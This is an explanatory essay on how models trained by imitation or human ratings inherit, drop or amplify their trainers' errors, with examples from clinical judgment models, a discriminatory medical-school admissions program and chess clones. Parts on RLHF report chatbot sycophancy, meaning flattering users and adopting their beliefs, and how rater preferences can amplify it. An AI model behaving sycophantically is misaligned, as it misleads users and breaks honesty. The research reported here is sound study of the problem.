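# Do models inherit the flaws of the people they imitate?

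## What it means for a model to copy particular people

Imitation learning trains a machine learning model to do a task from records of someone doing it, such as a driver's steering, a chess player's saved games, or answers that a company pays people to write for a chatbot. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the usual aim as replicating the expert's behavior rather than improving on it, and they warn that a poor expert can introduce bias and errors into the data. Related methods train a model to produce whatever people rate highly. Both approaches often rely on only a few people, sometimes just one. The question is which of those people's biases, fears and strategic habits carry over to the model, which disappear, and which become stronger.

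In April 2026, Meta set out to install software on its U.S.-based employees' computers that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. A spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that agents built for everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers, including how they navigate dropdown menus. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has since suspended the program after staff protests and an internal data leak. Suppose most employees reach a setting through four menus when a keyboard shortcut would do. A model that learns to predict their next click will learn to go through the four menus. If one employee sometimes clicks the wrong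 item and backs out, whether the model learns that slip depends on the training method and on how many colleagues make the same one.

### Three routes from a person to a model

The most direct way to make a model copy particular people is to train it on demonstrations, adjusting it until it predicts what the demonstrator did in each situation. Researchers who work on robots and games call this behavioral cloning. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and train it further on example answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, describe this step as training the model to imitate target responses.

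People can also shape a model by rating its work. In the common setup, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, and it gives each answer a score, r. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so it depends only on the gap between the scores. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

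It isn't always obvious whose behavior a model picks up in these ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, on demonstrations and ratings from annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI chose these annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about hard cases, and said that "we are aligning to our preferences". A flaw in such a model could come from the annotators or from the people who selected them.

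The third route, personalized cloning, tries to copy one named individual. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a clone of one team member from ten years of personal messages. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and puts the person's data into its prompt, retrieving relevant old messages during the conversation. Other groups have filled the prompt with two hours of interview transcripts or with a person's answers to a 500-question survey (a clone built from survey answers is called a digital twin). The alternative, fine-tuning on the person's messages, changes the model itself. The two techniques may copy different things about a person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning outperformed prompting, and another in which fine-tuning better captured everyday chat style while retrieval did better on personal opinions.

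They tested their own clone in a guessing game in which friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden partners and had to say which was the real author. The guessers picked the clone over a human friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the clone in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. Sounding like someone for ten minutes is also weak evidence that a clone would make that person's mistakes.

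### Why an ideal copy keeps the errors

Behavioral cloning has a precise objective. Write s for a situation, a for the action the demonstrator took there, and π(a|s) for the probability that the model gives to that action. Training looks for the model that minimizes

E[ −log π(a|s) ],

the average, over the demonstrators' data, of the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is small when the model gave high probability to what the person did, and large when it gave low probability. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the action was any good. As *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) points out, the objective takes the teacher's action as the exact target even when that action is noisy or suboptimal.

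The solution follows from splitting the penalty in two. If p(a|s) is the true frequency with which the demonstrators take action a in situation s, then

E[ −log π(a|s) ] = (entropy of p) + (divergence of π from p),

with both terms averaged over situations. Entropy measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are, and no choice of model changes it. The divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals p. So the best possible model is the one whose probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) gives the same split, and Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves the equality for controllers that act on a history of observations.

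Suppose that in one situation demonstrators do the right thing 80 times in 100 and the wrong thing 20 times. A model that assigns the right action a probability of 80% gets an average penalty of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns it 99% gets 0.93, because each of the 20 wrong actions adds a large penalty. The second model would perform better, but training pushes it back toward making the error a fifth of the time.

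The result describes an ideal, and practice departs from it in several ways:

- Yu assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrators. With finite data, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows that in the simplest case the solution copies observed frequencies in the situations that occur in the data and guesses uniformly in those that don't, which is how small errors can compound once a robot drifts off the recorded path.
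- The demonstrator may have had information that the model lacks. A driver who brakes on hearing a siren leaves a record in which, as far as a camera-only model can tell, the car sometimes brakes for no reason.
- Developers often have the model take its single most probable action instead of sampling. In the 80/20 case that removes the error completely. Where 60 demonstrators in 100 get it wrong, it makes the model wrong every time.

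### Random, systematic and shared error

How much an error matters therefore depends on how it is distributed across situations and people. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from psychological testing that treats each label as the truth plus three sources of error: the item, which may be ambiguous to everybody; the annotator, whose tendencies are stable from day to day; and the occasion, such as when the annotator is tired. If someone labels the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true, then labels it false an hour later, they have made a random error. Someone without medical training who rejects a correct claim about vitamin D both times has made a systematic error. A systematic error made by most people in the training pool is a shared error.

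In an invented example, three annotators, Anna, Ben and Carla, mark 100 names in news stories as places or organizations. Each mislabels 4 of the 80 ordinary names at random. Only Ben wrongly marks the 10 universities as places. All three make the same mistake with the 10 sports teams named after cities.

| Error | Wrong labels (Anna, Ben, Carla) | Share of labels wrong for those names |
|---|---|---|
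| Random slips, 80 ordinary names | 4, 4, 4 | 5% |
| Ben's systematic error, 10 universities | 0, 10, 0 | 33% |
| Shared error, 10 sports teams | 10, 10, 10 | 100% |

By the argument above, the last column also shows the probability that an ideal copy gives to the wrong label, provided that it learns from the kind of name and doesn't memorize individual slips. If the copy always outputs its most probable label, the slips disappear, as in any statistical model that averages over cases. Ben's habit disappears too, as it would in a majority vote, but the copy still mislabels the sports teams. If it had learned from Ben alone, it would also mislabel the universities every time.

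*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) reports that CoNLL, a widely used dataset of labeled names, contains both scattered labeling mistakes and sports teams repeatedly marked as locations. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) makes the general point that human label errors correlate with the text of the item, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

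Shared errors are also the hardest to find from the data alone, because quality control usually looks for disagreement and these errors produce none. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working under the same conditions may bias annotators in the same direction, and that agreement checks will not remove this bias. Mathematically, preference data determine annotators' biases only up to a common offset, according to *BA-DPO* (2026), so someone has to decide without relying on the data which traits count as bias and which as quality.

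### Copying, catering and acquiring

A model copies a flaw when it repeats something its demonstrators did wrong. Training on people's ratings is more likely to amplify a flaw than to copy it. Suppose raters choose between two equally accurate answers, one of which agrees with the user, and pick the agreeable one 60 times in 100. The reward model learns a score gap of about 0.4 in favor of agreement. A chatbot trained only to maximize the score would then agree every time, not 60% of the time. Developers normally penalize the chatbot for straying far from its starting point, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when this kind of bias in the raters produces a biased reward that optimization then amplifies.

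A model trained on people's ratings can learn to cater to a rater's flaw, and its behavior may not resemble the rater's own. For example, a vain rater who rewards flattery trains the model to flatter rather than to be vain. Predicting how the model will behave therefore requires knowing what the raters reward, which may be quite different from how they would behave in its place.

A model can also acquire a flaw that no demonstrator had. An expert who writes a short biography from knowledge gives correct dates. If the pretrained model has no reliable record of those dates, imitating the expert teaches it to state specific dates confidently, and it does the same for people it has learned almost nothing about. In a controlled experiment, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that a model's tendency to make things up rose linearly as it learned more of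 the examples containing new facts.

Becker and colleagues tried to fix the problem by deleting from the example answers every claim that the pretrained model could not consistently recall. When they asked a small model for 500 biographies, the share of its claims that a fact-checker could support rose from 36% to 56%. Much of the change came from the model being more cautious. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by about half. Still, the original example answers had taught the model to guess, even though the people who wrote them were honest.

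### What would show that a flaw came from particular people

Resemblance between a model and its trainers is the easiest evidence of copying to collect, but it can mislead. For example, researchers commonly blamed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and adopt their beliefs, on raters, who often prefer answers that match their own views. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families after each stage of training. The fine-tuned models showed at least 92% as much sycophancy before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Raters' preference for agreement may also be narrower than researchers usually assume. Across three preference datasets, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred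 answers were at most slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement. These results come from fairly small models, and they don't rule out people in general as a source, since people wrote much of the earlier training text, but they are evidence against raters being the main source.

A swap test gives better evidence. The experimenter trains two copies of the same model in the same way, each on data from a different group of people, and measures how the copies then differ. Because training involves chance, the difference counts as evidence only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs on identical data.

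Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, used a design close to this one. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers from a common pool, then tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On the study's measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those tuned on conservatives'. The gap was 4.7 points between White and Black raters and 3.4 between women and men. Each person rated only five answers, so the groups did not necessarily judge the same items, and raters within each group disagreed considerably. Even so, the choice of raters is the most likely explanation for the gaps. The test cannot show which group's model is the flawed one.

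A swap also cannot reveal a flaw that both groups share. If Anna's team and a rival team both mislabel sports teams, the two models will be equally wrong and the measured difference will be zero. Detecting a shared flaw requires a comparison with corrected data, such as the cleaned version of CoNLL produced by other researchers.

A pretrained language model has already learned from the writing of millions of other people. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds. They then scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. A small group of annotators is therefore rarely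 the only source of a language model's flaws, and their effect may be modest compared with that of pretraining. It can even be an improvement. On one of Yang and colleagues' tests, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, all three pretrained models did worse than the finished versions.

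## Early statistical copies of clinical psychologists and an admissions panel

Pretraining makes it hard to say which of a language model's flaws came from a particular group of annotators. The oldest copies of human experts don't have this problem because they are short equations with no earlier training. Everything in them comes from the expert's answers and the researcher's choice of inputs. By 1970 psychologists had spent a decade building such equations, and some had begun to ask whether an equation fitted to an expert's judgments could be more accurate than the expert. Researchers call this technique judgmental bootstrapping (it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name).

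### Building a model of a psychologist

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Clinicians had already diagnosed about half the patients as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic (an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety).

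To build a model of one psychologist, Goldberg took that person's ratings and used linear regression to find the weights that best reproduced them:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are a patient's test scores, w₁ to w₁₁ are the weights, and w₀ is a constant. "Best" means the smallest total squared difference between the predicted ratings and the psychologist's own. This step doesn't use the true diagnoses. If a psychologist relied too heavily on one score, the regression would also give that score too much weight, because that predicts the psychologist's ratings better. In modern terms this is behavioral cloning, with a very simple model and a squared penalty instead of the logarithmic one.

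Goldberg used the diagnoses only afterwards, to grade the psychologists and their models. Each was graded on validity, the correlation between its ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 for ratings unrelated to the diagnoses and 1 for a perfect match. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28, compared with 0.31 for the typical model.

Goldberg argued that an equation could do better than the clinician it was based on because a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction cause random errors, which can only lower accuracy. The equation avoids these errors because it always gives the same rating to the same scores.

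The task was a demanding test of the idea because clinicians widely believed that the signs of psychosis lay in patterns among the scores, where the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on another. An equation that only adds up weighted scores cannot represent such patterns. Goldberg was interested in settings without reliable outcome data, such as a suicide prevention center whose staff only occasionally learn what happened to a caller. Where good outcome data exist, it is better to fit an equation directly to the outcomes.

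### What a copy gains and what it loses

Whether a model will be more accurate than its judge depends on a formula from the 1960s, the lens model equation. It requires two regressions on the same scores, one that predicts the diagnoses and one that predicts the judge's ratings. The judge's validity, r_a, is then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

where

- R_e is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear prediction of them. It is the highest validity that any weighted sum of the scores can reach on these patients.
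- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of the judge's own model. Erratic judges have a low R_s, but so do steady judges who rely on patterns that a weighted sum can't express.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It measures how well the judge's weighting of the scores matches the best one, and equals 1 when the match is perfect.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of remainders, meaning the parts of the diagnoses and of the ratings that the regressions fail to predict. It is positive when a judge who departs from the equation tends to do so in the right direction.

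The formula follows from splitting both the ratings and the diagnoses into a part predicted by regression and a remainder. A regression's remainders are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of its inputs, so the predicted part of one is uncorrelated with the remainder of the other. Only the product of the two predicted parts and the product of the two remainders contribute to the correlation between ratings and diagnoses. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, which gives the first term. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²), which gives the second.

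The model's own ratings are a weighted sum with no remainder. Putting the model in the judge's place therefore makes R_s equal to 1 and removes the second term, so the model's validity is

r_m = G·R_e

For the typical psychologist, Goldberg found G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The two validities are then

r_m = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

r_a = (0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77) + (0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64) = 0.241 + 0.045 = 0.29

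The last figure differs slightly from the 0.28 that Goldberg reported because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.

The difference between the two validities is a gain minus a loss. The model gains G·R_e·(1 − R_s), or about 0.07, by applying the psychologist's weights with perfect consistency, and loses about 0.045 by ignoring everything the weights can't express. So the psychologists did see something real in the patterns, and the copy lost that skill along with the random error. The copy was still more accurate because removing the error raised validity more than losing the skill lowered it.

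A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, even when the correct answers don't follow a linear rule. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people a rule that combined an object's size, shape and color in a way that simple addition could not capture. After training, one person's judgments had a validity of 0.84, and a linear model of those judgments had a validity of 0.89.

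The advantage was small but fairly consistent. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and compared it with its psychologist on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Results varied by clinic. The typical model was more accurate in five of the seven patient samples, but in one sample of 181 patients the typical psychologist was ahead by 0.07.

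### What the 29 psychologists had in common

Goldberg also created a composite judge by averaging all 29 ratings of each patient, and fitted a model to the averages. This time the model did no better than the judge it copied.

| | G | R_s | C | Validity of judge | Validity of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

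Averaging the psychologists' ratings had already removed most of the inconsistency that a model would remove. Different psychologists' slips on a given patient tend to cancel out, so the averaged ratings were much closer to a weighted sum, with an R_s of 0.89. Perfect consistency could now add only about 0.04. Patterns that several psychologists recognized did not cancel out, and C rose to 0.13, so a model that ignored those patterns would now lose about 0.05. (Neural networks trained on many chess players can benefit from a similar majority vote.) Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally be a more powerful method than modeling them, though it takes more work because every expert has to judge every case.

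These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of error reduced accuracy. The best weighted sum of the scores reached a validity of 0.46, while a typical psychologist's weights, applied with perfect consistency, reached 0.31. Averaging the psychologists cancels most of their individual quirks, and the weights of the composite reached 0.33. The remaining gap of 0.13 comes mostly from weights that the psychologists as a group had wrong, so copying more psychologists would not have closed it. The scores were not hard to use, since simply adding three of them and subtracting two others gave a validity of 0.44.

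Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser, who expected a model of several judges to correct for the judges' fluctuations and idiosyncrasies. But they warned that if the judges shared misconceptions about which information mattered, the model would use a poor strategy too.

A model built from a single psychologist also kept that person's quirks. The models' validity ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. The patients, scores and fitting method were identical, so the comparison is close to a swap test, and the difference between the least and most accurate models can only come from the psychologists they copied. That difference is about nine times the average gain from replacing a psychologist with a model.

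It is difficult to choose a good expert to model without knowing the true diagnoses. Goldberg found no relationship between the psychologists' consistency (R_s) and their accuracy. Even knowing who was most accurate was not enough, because the best model came from the psychologist ranked third in accuracy.

### Does the pattern hold for other judges?

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, including loan officers predicting whether a firm would repay, meteorologists estimating the chance of hail and students guessing how long runners would take to finish a marathon. The 1,110 models had an average validity 0.07 higher than that of the human judges, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The models did at least as well as the people in about four-fifths of the tasks.

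The exceptions include a study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The models did worse than the judges by 0.14 to 0.19. According to the lens model equation, a model with any validity can do worse than its judge only if the judge's departures from the weighted sum carry real information. So these judges used information that their models didn't capture. It isn't clear what that information was, and in another study of nearly the same task, the models did better than the judges by 0.05.

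The average gain was 0.12 for copies of novices and 0.03 for copies of experts, perhaps because novices are less consistent. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the gains rose to 0.17 for novices and 0.22 for experts, reversing the order. The evidence for an overall gain is much better than the evidence about whether copies of novices or experts gain more.

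*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), an earlier and larger review, collected lens model statistics for 259 task settings from 78 papers. On average, the judges had a validity of 0.55, models of them had 0.64, and the best weighted sum of the available information had 0.79. By the same reasoning as before, inconsistency lowered the judges' validity by roughly 0.09 and wrong weights lowered it by about 0.15. The larger part of the shortfall therefore came from the wrong weights, which a copy keeps. Many of the settings were laboratory tasks, which may explain why these judges did so much better than Goldberg's psychologists.

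People also chose worse weights when they had more information to combine. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three pieces of information and 0.71 in tasks with more. Goldberg's psychologists, who had 11 scores to combine, had a G of 0.68, which fits this pattern.

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested the method on a problem where many people share a particular misconception. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one in the Southern Hemisphere. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and replaced the estimates with the curve's values. Among people who worked unaided, the curves reduced the average error of 16.1°F by 0.75°F. Among people who could first consult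 the temperatures of a US city of their choice, the curves reduced the average error of 12.7°F by 0.63°F.

In both groups the copy removed about 5% of the error. It helped most with the southern cities and had no clear effect on the American ones. This was a narrower test than Goldberg's, because each curve only smoothed the 12 estimates it was fitted to, without predicting new cases. Averaging neighboring months worked about as well.

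The researchers suspected that some participants didn't know the seasons are reversed in the Southern Hemisphere. Someone who thinks Sydney is hottest in July will give 12 estimates that peak in July, and a smooth curve through them will peak in July too. Correcting this kind of mistake takes knowledge that the estimates don't contain. Being able to look up a US city reduced the average error by 3.4°F, more than four times as much as smoothing did. For cities in the Southern Hemisphere, participants as a whole gained little by adjusting the US figures. The 10% of participants who knew the most about weather reduced the error greatly, as one would expect if they knew to reverse the seasons.

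### An admissions program that copied a panel

The copies in these studies were less accurate than they could have been because they kept the judges' systematic errors. Keeping such errors led St George's Hospital Medical School in London to turn applicants away because of their sex or race.

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, began writing a program to take over the first round of admissions. The school received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen, who was one of the readers, studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and designed the program to mimic them, partly to save time and partly in the hope that every applicant would get the same treatment. He worked out the scoring rules himself, rather than using regression as Goldberg had,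 and adjusted them until the results matched the panel's.

In 1979 the panel and the program both graded that year's applicants, and the correlation between their gradings was 90 to 95%. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. Its rules penalized women and applicants who seemed not to be white. Since the national application form did not ask about race, the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average.

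Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the penalties by chance. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he walked past an office in November 1986 while an administrator was entering applications. He asked the administrator to record the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the program returned a score of 19, low enough for an interview. He then asked the administrator to record the same applicant as a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum describes.

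Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial the *British Medical Journal* published in response, reported that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year were refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

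Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program reproduced the panel's bias and added none. This is probably right, but the close match with the panel is weak evidence for it. The penalties changed the decision for about 60 of 2,000 applicants, or 3%. A program without penalties would therefore have agreed with Franglen's in about 97% of cases and might have matched the panel nearly as well. So might a program whose penalties were too harsh. The match therefore can't show that the panel's own bias was worth 15 points rather than 5 or 25. The better evidence is that Franglen, when an internal committee questioned the rules, replied that he had derived them from past admissions.

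For the same reason, agreement with the panel was a poor safety check. If the selectors discriminate, a program that discriminates in the same way will agree with them more often than a fair program would. The school's administrators took the high rate of agreement as proof that the program could replace the selectors.

Comparing St George's with other schools would not have revealed the discrimination either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and Lowry and Macpherson described its record as better than most London medical schools'. A school that discriminates can still compare well if the others discriminate more.

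The people best placed to notice the problem did little about it. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. The administrator who later showed Collier the program had raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. The commission criticized the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who knew had not reported it.

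### What consistency does to a bias

Franglen had hoped that consistency would make admissions fairer, and in Goldberg's study consistency was the model's only advantage over the clinicians. But if the errors that remain after inconsistency is removed work against particular people, consistency harms those people, because inconsistent judges would sometimes have let them through.

Suppose a school has five assessors and sends each application to one of them at random. Three assessors take 25 points off for a foreign-sounding name and two take off nothing. A program fitted to their average will take 15 points off every applicant with such a name. If such an applicant's record is 10 points above the cutoff for an interview, the assessors will reject them three times in five and the program will reject them every time. If the record is 20 points above the cutoff, the assessors will still reject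 them three times in five, but the program will never reject them.

Copying the assessors keeps the average penalty the same but replaces the chance variation in their judgments with a fixed cutoff that is 15 points higher for one group. Whether more people lose interviews as a result depends on how many are close to the cutoff. This can't be determined for St George's, because after 1982 the panel no longer graded the applications that the program screened.

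To reproduce a bias, a copy also needs inputs that contain the information the bias depends on. Goldberg's models received only 11 test scores, so a patient's surname could not affect the result. Franglen's program could penalize applicants by race only because he had it infer their race from their names and birthplaces. Leaving those out would have removed that penalty, although other details on the form might have partly indicated race.

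But writing the bias into a program made it much easier to prove. Collier could change two entries, keep everything else the same, and watch the score change. This test wouldn't work on a human assessor, who would remember having just read the application. According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was exposed because it had put its biases into a computer program.

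There is a further reason not to treat inconsistency as mere waste. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, considers an algorithm that learns from the same kind of records but has a different target. Instead of predicting whom the screener would choose, it predicts how well the chosen candidates go on to perform. In Cowgill's theoretical model there are two types of candidate, and type 1 is more likely to pass a later test. The screener is biased toward type 0, and picks a type 1 candidate only when

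r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

where p₁ and p₀ are the two types' chances of passing, r is the screener's reward for choosing someone who passes, b is the strength of the bias, and η is a random influence such as the screener's mood. If b is large and η hardly varies, the screener almost never picks type 1, and the records contain almost no evidence of how those candidates would have done. If η varies enough, some of them get through by luck. Their test results then show the algorithm that they are the better choice.

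Cowgill's result is theoretical, and he thinks the conditions for completely eliminating bias are too extreme to be likely in real data. Still, it implies that a medical school with erratic assessors might have been able to learn from its students' exam results that its penalties were unjustified. Franglen's program could not have learned this, however erratic the assessors were, because it was designed to match the panel's gradings.

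## Chess models trained on one player's games

Nobody could work out how harsh the St George's panel had been, because the applicants had no independent score to compare with its decisions. Chess programs have been stronger than any human since 2005, so a program such as Stockfish can score a player's decisions independently by estimating how much each move helped or hurt the player. Players also leave long records on Lichess, a free chess website with a public database, where people have played almost two billion games and some members have played tens of thousands each.

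Researchers measure mistakes by using the chess engine Stockfish to value each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They convert that value into a chance of winning based on how often players with such positions went on to win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

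### Maia, a copy of typical players

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues built Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a person will play, whether or not the move is good. It has nearly the same design as Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, but Maia learned from human games through behavioral cloning. Each of its nine versions imitates a population of players rather than an individual, and was trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100 (well below the Lichess average) to 1900 (a strong amateur).

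On new games, Maia's first choice matched the human move between 46% and 53% of the time, depending on the version and the players. The best version of Leela reached 46%, and the best version of Stockfish 41%. Websites usually weaken Stockfish for amateurs by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this did not make its moves more like an amateur's. The strongest versions of Stockfish best predicted the moves of people at almost every skill level, so a program can lose as often as a weak player without making the same mistakes.

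Each version of Maia was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. But the 1100 and 1900 versions chose the same move in 65% of positions, more often than any version of Maia agreed with an engine. Much of what Maia learned is common to players of very different strength.

When Maia searched possible continuations before choosing a move, as chess engines do, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. This may be because looking ahead reveals mistakes that people overlook.

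Maia was better than Leela at predicting blunders, though both did worse on blunders than on good moves. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports the same weakness in a newer model, which predicts too few blunders because it favors the most common human move. The paper says that all earlier models of human chess share this limit. Always playing the most common move removes the less common mistakes, as in the earlier 80/20 example, which is one way a model can become stronger than the players it learned from.

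Otter's results also show that some apparently random errors have a pattern. For example, a player's hurried mistakes look random if the model's input doesn't include the clock. Otter's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.9% when Kumar S added the last 20 moves to its input, and to 55.2% when he added the time control and the clock.

### Which human biases appear in Maia's play

Chess writers have described several kinds of good move that people tend to miss. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) checked the 1900 version of Maia for blind spots of this kind listed in a 2012 book. They had Maia and Leela play as a team against Stockfish, and collected 10,000 positions in which the two recommended different moves. Leela had never learned from human games, so it provided a comparison without human habits.

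Most of the biases appeared in Maia's play. Maia captured pieces and gave check more often than Leela, which fits the human preference for forceful moves over quiet ones. It also castled more and brought out its knights, bishops and queen more readily, as chess clubs teach beginners to do. It made fewer moves on the flanks, which fits people's tendency to focus on the center. But it showed no bias against moving pieces backward, although people are thought to overlook retreats.

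Shoresh and Loewenstein counted types of moves without checking whether each move was a mistake. A preference for captures is only a flaw when a quieter move would have been better. The lack of a bias against retreats is also hard to interpret, since Leela may avoid retreats as much as people do, or players rated around 1900 may not avoid them much.

### Four hundred personal models

Maia can only pick up biases that are common among its players. One person's peculiar mistakes disappear among millions of games, just as Ben's habit with universities disappears in a majority vote. To capture such individual mistakes, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, made personalized clones of 400 Lichess players. The researchers expected this to fail because they doubted that individual players differed enough.

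Each clone began as Maia 1900 and was trained further on 80% of one player's games. Starting from another version of Maia made little difference. Starting from random weights made the clones much less accurate, so a clone depends heavily on what Maia learned from other players.

On games they had not trained on, the clones predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best-matching version of Maia. The researchers left out the first five moves by each side, which players often repeat from game to game. The clones had an advantage on moves of every quality, from the best to serious blunders. How much they gained depended on how many games the player had played:

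| Player's games | Closest Maia | Personalized clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Training on only 1,000 games made the model worse. The researchers suspect that the network overfit, memorizing accidental features of the small sample. A player's random slips are a likely example, because they help predict the games in the sample but not later ones.

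### Recognizing players by their mistakes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then used the clones to identify players. They took 100 games by one of the 400 players, had every clone predict that player's moves, and picked the player whose clone predicted the most moves correctly. This method identified the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing.

A small but steady advantage in predicting moves is enough to single out one player, so the clones need not be nearly perfect copies. Suppose that 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and that the right clone predicts 55% of them while the others predict 50%. The right clone will get about 1,650 moves correct and each of the others about 1,500. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 27 moves, much less than the gap of 150.

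Opening habits made the task easier. Success fell to 95% when the researchers ignored the first five moves by each side, and to 55% when they ignored the first 15. Part of the drop comes from having fewer moves to judge by. By the fifteenth move, almost none of the positions had occurred in the training games, so the clones could not have reached 55% by remembering positions.

The researchers repeated the test using only blunders. Their definition of a blunder covered about 35% of all moves, so it included many ordinary mistakes as well as serious ones. The clones identified the right player from blunders alone 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than from all the moves.

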